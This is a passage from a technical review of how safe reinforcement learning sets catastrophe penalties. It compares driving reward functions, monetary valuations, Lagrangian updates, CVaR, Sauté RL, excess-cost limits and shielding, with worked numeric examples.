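In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a car receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. The penalty for a collision is C × (1 + 0.1v), where C is at most 1. At 10 metres per second, the largest penalty is 2, which the reward for eight waypoints offsets. If the smaller reward terms are ignored, driving is better than staying parked as long as the car covers more than about 0.4 km per collision. This penalty is even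 more lenient than the one in LeTS-Drive.

Other recent examples are no stricter. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses a penalty of 500 for a collision and a bonus of 200 for reaching the goal, so if only these two terms are counted, five successful trips offset two crashes. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and a bonus of 25 for reaching the destination, so by the same calculation three successful trips offset hitting five pedestrians on other trips.

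However, a lenient reward function doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous driver. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on Gigaflow, the system from Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues' *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Gigaflow's policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving among copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents, which Sisask and colleagues put at more than 3 million km. If a car can avoid a collision by braking slightly earlier, even a small penalty makes braking worthwhile, so the indifference point only matters when avoiding a collision means giving up a lot of reward.

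Collision rates also depend on how the other vehicles drive. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained cars among copies of themselves and found that they rarely collided in that traffic, but not when a different model controlled the other vehicles. A reward function that lets a car crash often and still score well offers little protection when conditions change.

### From monetary values

To avoid arbitrary weights, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, as the expected change in net profit across everyone affected. For deaths, governments already use the value of a statistical life, which converts a small reduction in the risk of death into a sum of money. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, preventing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60.

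The figure gives a reasonable result for ordinary driving. At roughly one death per 100 million miles, the expected cost of deaths is about 12 cents a mile. For the delivery robot with three options, suppose each unit of reward is worth a dollar and a catastrophe kills one person. Working slowly instead of stopping brings in $8 but adds a 0.0000009 risk of catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $10.44, so the robot should stop unless the delivery is worth more than that.

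Setting M to the dollar value of a death works only if M is a fixed penalty. If the designer sets M to 11.6 million in a constraint, training multiplies it by λ, so the agent's objective may value a death at far more or far less than $11.6 million. Keeping the intended value requires fixing λ at 1, but then the budget has no effect.

The value of a statistical life comes from decisions about small risks. Applying it to an event that could kill thousands assumes that a thousand deaths are a thousand times as bad as one, and leaves out any wider disruption. Other harms are harder to price. Knox and colleagues point out that breaking a traffic law can lead to fines, time in court or even prison, with no obvious conversion between them. They also warn against double counting, since separate penalties for collisions and repairs would both cover damage to the car.

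### From theoretical thresholds

The theorems on finite penalties let a designer choose the cost without judging how bad the catastrophe is. The cost only has to exceed the threshold K*, or the Minmax penalty in a noisy world. But the designer rarely knows all the inputs needed to calculate these values. The designer sets the reward function and the discount, but usually doesn't know the longest time between the point of no return and the failure, or how much control the agent has over its own safety.

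Errors in these inputs can greatly change the required penalty. In the bound by Thomas and colleagues, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a time to failure of 100 steps requires a penalty of about 1.7 per step, while 300 steps requires about 19. A designer who assumed 100 steps when failure can take 300 would set the penalty at about one-eleventh of the required size.

A wide safety margin guards against such errors, but it can make the agent stop if every useful action carries a little risk, as with the three-option robot.

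### By tuning or automatic adjustment

Most researchers adjust the cost until the agent behaves well. Knox and colleagues found out how eight of the reward functions were designed, and all eight involved trial and error. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) explain that this is hard to avoid because a hand-set collision penalty is difficult to interpret and depends heavily on the size of every other reward, and there are no intuitive guidelines for setting it. In later work on a risk-aware driving reward, Abouelazm and colleagues also tuned the weight on collisions and other trip-ending events by experiment.

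Tuning the collision penalty can work when collisions are common. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) varied it between 1 and 5, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Larger collision penalties made the car more cautious, while larger penalties for each action made it faster but riskier.

A few thousand test episodes can't distinguish a setting with a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe from one with twice that risk. The designer would therefore choose the setting with better everyday performance, which is often the one with the lower penalty.

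Knox and colleagues also worry that tuning fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Designers probably train the final agent for longer than the test agents, so it has more time to exploit flaws that the tests didn't reveal. Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate to change the reward when an agent's behaviour reveals something about what people want, but not just to make a particular algorithm perform better.

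Sisask and colleagues reduce the number of training runs by choosing C at random for each simulated car and giving it to the network as an input. A single policy therefore learns to drive at many levels of caution, and the designer can pick a level after training. They used the highest value of C in their tests. The designer still has to set the range of C before training, and no setting within that range can make the car avoid catastrophes more strongly than the highest value does.

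Methods that set the penalty automatically also need catastrophes to occur in training. The dual update adjusts λ for a given M and d, so it can't choose M. If no catastrophe occurs in training and nothing else has a cost, the measured cost is always zero and λ falls to zero, which makes the effective penalty zero even if M is a billion. With the learned penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, M doesn't have to be set by hand, but the agent still has to enter unsafe states to learn which ones to avoid.

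### Several catastrophes on one scale

An agent may be able to cause several kinds of catastrophe, and each needs its own cost. The simplest reward functions use the same cost for all of them. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise penalties that are the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. They recommend varying the penalty with the severity of the collision and the type of road user, and they consider speed at impact a practical measure of severity. Estimating the actual damage is feasible in a simulator but extremely difficult on a real road.

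The ratio between the costs of two events determines how they trade off against each other. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* uses a penalty of 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian, so three vehicle collisions are penalized as much as two pedestrian collisions. Leaving the road has the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian. *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024) gives speeding and collisions the same weight, 100, and explains that both weights are large enough to prevent violations.

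Widely separated costs cause a different problem, because the largest one dominates the expected cost. Suppose a warehouse robot can break a window (cost 1,000), injure someone (1 million) or start a fire that destroys the building (1 billion), with a shared budget of 1. If the robot can't reduce the risk of fire below one in a billion, fire alone uses the whole budget, and the constraint forbids any chance of breaking a window. If the robot later finds a way to halve the risk of fire, it may use the freed budget to raise the risk of injury by one in two million.

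If each event contributes 0.3 to the expected cost, the fire also accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance, although it happens only three times in 10 billion episodes. Training will almost never include a real fire, and a single false fire alarm would add more cost than a million broken windows.

Some methods rank the objectives without weights. Abouelazm and colleagues describe lexicographic ordering, in which the agent considers objectives one at a time in order of importance. This method can't treat two objectives as equally important, and someone has to tune a threshold for each one. As an alternative, they suggest rulebooks, which rank rules by priority without thresholds and can leave part of the order unspecified.

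### Severities with heavy tails

Using a single M also means treating every catastrophe of the same kind as equally bad. If severity varies, the expected-cost constraint depends on the average severity, which can be very hard to estimate when a few events are far worse than the rest.

A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest catastrophe has a severity of 1, the probability that a catastrophe is worse than x is

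1/x^a

where the tail exponent a is lower for heavier tails. The average severity is a/(a − 1) when a is above 1. This gives 3 at a = 1.5, 11 at a = 1.1 and 101 at a = 1.01. At a = 1 or below, the average is infinite. A small error in the estimated exponent can therefore change the correct M tenfold.

At a = 1.1, half of the average comes from catastrophes at least a thousand times as severe as the smallest, and only about one catastrophe in 2,000 is that bad. A record of 100 catastrophes has a 95 per cent chance of containing none that severe, so its average will usually be far too low. Halving the typical error would take a record with about 2,000 times as many catastrophes.

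In theory, an infinite average cost gives a hard constraint, just as an infinite M does. But the cost measured in any training batch is finite, so the dual update uses a finite estimate that keeps growing as the agent encounters more and worse catastrophes.

Real losses have some upper limit, such as the value of everything that could be destroyed, so their average is finite. But the average depends on where the designer puts the limit, and few designers could defend a limit of a million over a limit of a billion. At a = 0.5, a limit of a million gives an average of about 2,000, while a limit of a billion gives about 63,000.

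Setting M from a tolerated probability avoids this problem, because the designer only has to define which events count as catastrophes and how often they may happen. All catastrophes then have the same cost, so the constraint gives an agent no reason to prefer one that injures a single person over one that destroys a town.

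## Formulations that do not depend on the size of the cost

A designer who knows the tolerated probability of a catastrophe can write it into the constraint and leave M out. Other methods limit the cost of the worst episodes instead of the average cost, let the agent see how much cost it has already incurred, or block dangerous actions before the agent takes them. Each of these methods removes only some of the four difficulties that a huge cost brings: choosing M, noisy estimates, a growing multiplier and over-caution.

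### A cap on the probability itself

A designer who adopts Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on risk gives the catastrophe a cost of 1 instead of M, with its own constraint:

p ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerated probability. If only catastrophes have a cost, this is the huge-cost constraint with δ = d/M.

The training equations also match, apart from the units. With a multiplier μ, the Lagrangian is

J(π) − μ(p(π) − δ)

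and substituting μ = λM and δ = d/M gives the huge-cost version. The multiplier μ is therefore the effective penalty itself, which should be 2,000 in the two-policy example.

The change of units makes the dual update much easier to set. Under the huge-cost rule, λ changes by η(Mp̂ − d) in each round, where p̂ is the measured share of episodes with a catastrophe. Multiplying by M shows that the effective penalty changes by

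ηM²(p̂ − δ)

A huge cost thus multiplies the step size by M². In the earlier batch example, with η = 0.00001 and M = 1,000,000, the step size for the effective penalty is 10 million, and one catastrophe in a batch of 1,000 raises the penalty by 9,900. A designer who works with μ can see that a step size of 100,000 would raise the penalty by only 99, about 5 per cent of its correct value.

Ordinary costs can keep their own budget and multiplier, so better packaging no longer leaves room for more catastrophes.

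Most batches still contain no catastrophe, so the sampling problem remains. Importance sampling helps as much as before. If the critic estimates such small probabilities poorly, the designer can scale up both the signal and the cap by the same factor.

Over-caution also remains if the cap is too strict. With δ = 0.0000005, the three-option robot stops in 56 per cent of its episodes, the same share as with M = 2,000,000 and a budget of 1. With δ = 0, the multiplier can never fall.

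### Limiting the worst episodes

A CVaR constraint limits the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes. Suppose α is 0.01, only catastrophes have a cost, and one episode in a thousand contains a catastrophe. Out of a million episodes, the worst 10,000 include all 1,000 catastrophes and 9,000 episodes that cost nothing, so their average cost is M/10. In general, for p ≤ α,

CVaR = Mp/α

Requiring this to be at most d gives

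p ≤ αd/M

The cap is tighter than the expected-cost cap by a factor of α, but it still depends on M. For a single event, limiting the worst 1 per cent of episodes has the same effect as multiplying M by 100.

A CVaR limit makes it harder for the agent to avoid ordinary damage by risking a catastrophe. In the earlier example with M = 5,000 and d = 1, the agent gave up a careless policy that scratched the goods every time and instead went fast in a fifth of its episodes. With a CVaR limit at α = 0.01, it could go fast in only 0.2 per cent of its episodes, for a return of 8.004. The careless policy still meets the limit and earns 8.3, so the agent chooses it. If the careless policy earned less than 8.004, the agent would go back to risking a catastrophe.

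When catastrophes are common enough that p is above α, the worst fraction α of episodes are all catastrophes and CVaR equals M. If an untrained agent reduces its risk from 5 to 2 per cent, CVaR at α = 0.01 does not change, so the constraint does not guide the agent towards lower risk. Once p is below α, the relative error in the measured CVaR is the same as the relative error in p. Because the cap is tighter, checking compliance takes 1/α times as many episodes for the same M.

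In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) tested a CVaR constraint as an approximation to a limit on the cost of every episode. It failed on a simulated robot arm and did fairly well on Safety Gym navigation tasks, but a significant number of episodes still went over the limit. Costs in these tests built up gradually, so the results are weak evidence about one-off catastrophes.

### A limit on every episode

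A worst-case constraint requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the budget d with probability 1, so it forbids any catastrophe whose cost M exceeds d. With a budget of 1, a cost of 1.01 rules out the catastrophe as firmly as a cost of a billion. M only has to exceed the whole budget. With d = 25 and M = 20, the constraint would permit one catastrophe in an episode whose other costs total at most 5.

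The drawback is that the problem has no solution if every policy carries some risk. The three-option robot has a catastrophe probability of 0.0000001 even when it stops, so none of its options satisfies the constraint. Allowing the total cost to exceed d with probability at most δ restores a solution when δ is large enough. If only catastrophes have a cost and M is above d, this chance constraint is equivalent to the cap on the probability of catastrophe.

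A worst-case constraint is also impossible to confirm by sampling alone, since no finite number of safe episodes proves that the risk is zero.

When ordinary costs add up during an episode, the agent also needs to know how much it has already incurred. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station. Whether a detour is safe depends on how much energy the car has already used. Several methods therefore add the accumulated cost to the agent's state.

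The accumulated cost is of little use for predicting a one-off catastrophe. If nothing else has a cost, it stays at zero until the catastrophe happens, and by then the episode is already over the limit. The way these methods penalise the agent once it exceeds the limit matters more for catastrophes.

### Sauté RL

Sauté RL tracks the remaining budget z. It starts at z = d and changes after each step according to

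new z = (z − cost of the step)/γ_c

where γ_c is the discount on costs. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1 in their experiments, so each cost is simply subtracted. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty n at every step instead.

There is no multiplier to grow, and any standard learning method can train the agent on the modified task. The limit would be enforced exactly only if n were infinite, so in practice the designer uses a large finite value.

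Once M exceeds the budget, its size no longer matters, but the designer has to choose n instead. The total penalty also depends on when the catastrophe happens. With n = 200 and no discounting, the fast policy in the two-policy example becomes unattractive only if the penalty applies for more than about ten steps, for a total of about 2,000. The total penalty for a catastrophe in the last few steps of an episode would be too small to deter the agent, while the total for one at the start of a 200-step episode would be about 40,000.

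Making n huge brings back familiar problems. At n = 100,000, an early catastrophe in a 200-step episode would cost about 20 million, enough to make the three-option robot stop. Sootla and colleagues varied n on a simulated double pendulum whose rewards per step were between 0 and 1. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit. The number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, although the differences were small, and they attribute the rise to numerical problems. This result is unusually direct evidence that a larger penalty can make a trained agent less safe.

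In a pendulum swing-up task, three common learning methods kept every test episode within the limit when combined with Sauté RL, while Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization did not. Each method had five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. By the rule used earlier, 500 episodes without a violation support only the claim that the risk is below about 0.6 per cent. In Safety Gym, a few episodes with Sauté RL exceeded the limit.

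*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) later reported less favourable results for a PPO version of Sauté RL. In six of 16 navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, even its average cost was above the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that a flat penalty gives the agent little guidance because it treats all violations as equally bad. That objection matters less for a single catastrophe, which has only one level of severity.

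Sootla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training.

### Penalising only the episodes that go over the limit

An ordinary Lagrangian penalises every unit of cost, even in episodes that stay well within the budget. In 2024, Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, proposed penalising only the episodes that exceed it. The agent sees its accumulated cost, and its reward follows three rules:

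- While the total is within the limit, the reward is unchanged.
- On the step that takes the total over the limit, the agent loses λ times the whole cost so far.
- On every later step, it loses λ times the cost of that step.

Dividing each deduction by γ^t cancels the discount on rewards, so an episode over the limit loses λ times its total cost, however late the violation happens. At γ = 0.99, the division multiplies a deduction at step 500 by about 152, so the critic has to learn from even larger numbers.

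Jiang and colleagues compare their method with a Lagrangian on an example with three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two routes earn 8 and cost 5, and the third earns 3 and costs 3. The Lagrangian penalises all three, so the third route becomes the best only when 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 2.5. Their method penalises only the two routes that exceed the limit, so the third becomes the best when 3 exceeds 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 1.

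As in the two-policy example, the best policy under an expected-cost limit is not the unique optimum under either fixed penalty. That policy takes a high-cost route half the time, with an average cost of exactly 4 and an average reward of 5.5.

For a catastrophe with no ordinary costs, the method offers no advantage over a fixed penalty. Safe episodes have zero cost, so an ordinary Lagrangian does not penalize them either. Both methods subtract λM when a catastrophe occurs, so the penalty still depends on M.

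#### A penalty calculated from two returns

The theory behind the method does offer a useful way to choose the penalty. Let J_max be the best return without any constraint, and J_safe the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that the probability of exceeding the limit is at most δ if

λ ≥ (J_max − J_safe)/(δd)

The reasoning is simple. An agent can gain at most J_max − J_safe by taking risks, so the best policy never accepts an expected penalty larger than that. For a catastrophe, the expected penalty is λMp, which gives

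p ≤ (J_max − J_safe)/(λM)

In the two-policy example, J_max is 10 and J_safe is 8, so an effective penalty of 20,000 guarantees a risk of at most one in 10,000, and a penalty of 2 million guarantees at most one in a million. A penalty just above 2,000 would rule out the catastrophe, but finding that threshold requires knowing the fast policy's risk. Calculating the bound requires only the two returns, which are much easier to estimate than a tiny probability. For the bound to apply, there must be a policy with no risk, and the agent must find the best policy for the penalty it faces.

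#### Adjusting the penalty

In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a chosen λ and cut it by 5 per cent whenever the highest cost in a recent group of episodes stays below the limit. They never raise it, and they stop cutting at a minimum value. This keeps λ from growing, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. Most groups of episodes contain none, so λ keeps shrinking. It falls to a tenth of its starting value after 45 cuts and eventually reaches the minimum, which the designer has to choose.

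One version of the method, Safe SAC, also restricts which actions the agent can choose. It adds the cost so far to a critic's estimate of future cost and looks for actions that keep the total within the limit. In two Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with a limit of 15, Safe SAC earned the highest return among the methods that met the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization earned about as much but exceeded the limit. These results are averages over five runs, and costs were frequent in both tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the initial penalty and its minimum may need tuning for each environment.

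### Limiting the excess cost

Moghimi and Ávila Pires keep reward and cost separate and constrain the excess, the amount by which an episode's total cost exceeds a budget b. In its strict form, the constraint is

average of max(0, total cost − b) ≤ 0

One formulation requires the average excess over the budget to be zero. An episode that stays under the budget has an excess of zero, so it can't offset one that goes over. The average excess can therefore be zero only if the probability of exceeding the budget is zero, which makes this a worst-case constraint.

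The agent sees a running total called the stock, which starts at −b and rises with each cost. Training uses many different budgets, so a designer can choose one afterwards without retraining. Each budget has its own multiplier, updated by

new λ = max(0, λ + η(average excess − ε))

The small tolerance ε lets λ fall when the measured excess is lower than ε. Moghimi and Ávila Pires used 0.000001 in their main experiments. In the navigation task CarGoal1, with a budget of zero, the agent earned a return of 13.3 with no tolerance, 26.2 with this tolerance and 28.4 with a tolerance of 0.0001. Its average cost rose only from 0.8 to 1.8. The low return with no tolerance is further evidence that an agent becomes over-cautious when its multiplier can't fall.

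The tolerance makes M matter again. If an episode has a catastrophe with probability p and no other costs, its average excess is p(M − b), so the constraint becomes

p ≤ ε/(M − b)

With M = 1,000,000 and b = 25, this permits about one catastrophe in a trillion episodes. One catastrophe in a batch of 1,000 would raise λ by about 1,000η, and each batch without one would lower it by only 0.000001η. Reversing the increase would take about a billion such batches. The method also keeps λ between fixed limits, so in practice the upper limit would determine the penalty.

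#### What the critic can see

The critic in this method predicts 100 quantiles of the future cost, evenly spaced from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile, instead of only the average. If the chance of a catastrophe from some state is below 0.5 per cent and nothing else has a cost, even the 99.5th percentile is zero. A perfectly trained critic would then predict no excess, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the catastrophe, whatever the size of M or λ. The critic could still predict an excess in states where a catastrophe has become more likely, but by then it may be too late to avoid the catastrophe.

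#### Results on frequent costs

The table shows results for CarGoal1 at a budget of 25, from the main method and three variants.

| What the method limits | Agent sees its stock | Budgets in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | no | one | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Average cost | yes | many | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Excess cost | yes | many | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
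| Excess cost | yes | one | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

The first agent's average cost was below the limit, but it exceeded the limit in almost a third of its episodes. Limiting the excess greatly reduced these violations, with a modest loss of return, but did not come close to enforcing the strict constraint. With the main method (third row), the episodes over budget had an average cost of 31.4, so the average excess was about 0.6, compared with a tolerance of 0.000001.

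The main method also earned far more on this task than standard baselines, namely a Lagrangian version of PPO (14.8) and the PPO version of Sauté RL (9.6). Most of this advantage probably comes from other design choices, such as the critic, because the first agent in the table had the same design with an ordinary Lagrangian and earned 36.7.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tried separate limits for three kinds of cost in a harder version of the task. An agent with a budget of 15 for each kind earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while an agent with a single budget of 25 for all three earned 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. Separating costs therefore does not always reduce reward, though none of these costs was a rare catastrophe.

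### Blocking unsafe actions

Shielding adds a separate component, the shield, which checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it with a safe one if it could lead to a catastrophe. The reward and the cost stay the same, and the designer doesn't need M or a multiplier. The shield can work from the first episode of training.

A shield needs accurate information about what each action could lead to, as well as a safe alternative. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so a shield could force it to brake before a pedestrian is less than 10 metres away. On a wet road where braking is half as strong, the car needs 20 metres. A shield built for dry roads would intervene too late there, while one that always used the 20-metre distance would make the car brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

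The quality of the model thus determines how safe and how overcautious the shield is. Sootla and colleagues point out that methods based on control theory make strong assumptions, such as partial knowledge of the model and an initial safe policy. If the shield relies on a critic trained on the agent's own episodes, as the action filter in Safe SAC does, the sampling problem returns. The shield also has to stay in place after training, because an agent that has never faced the consequences of a dangerous action may not have learned to avoid it.

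| Method | Choosing M | Noisy estimates | Multiplier growth | Over-caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability cap | removed, but the designer chooses δ | remain | easier to control, except at δ = 0 or an impossible cap | remains if δ is close to the lowest achievable risk |
| CVaR limit | remains, with a cap of αd/M | remain, with a tighter cap to check | remains | begins at a smaller M |
| Worst-case limit | removed if M is above d | remain | remains if training uses a multiplier | no solution if every policy has some risk |
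| Flat penalty of Sootla and colleagues | replaced by choosing n | remain | removed | remains if n is too large |
| Over-limit penalty of Jiang and colleagues | replaced by choosing λM | remain | removed | reduced for ordinary costs only |
| Excess limit of Moghimi and Ávila Pires | remains through the tolerance | remain, and the critic can miss rare events | limited by an upper bound on λ | reduced by the tolerance |
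| Shielding | removed | removed if the designer has a reliable model | removed | depends on how cautious the model is |
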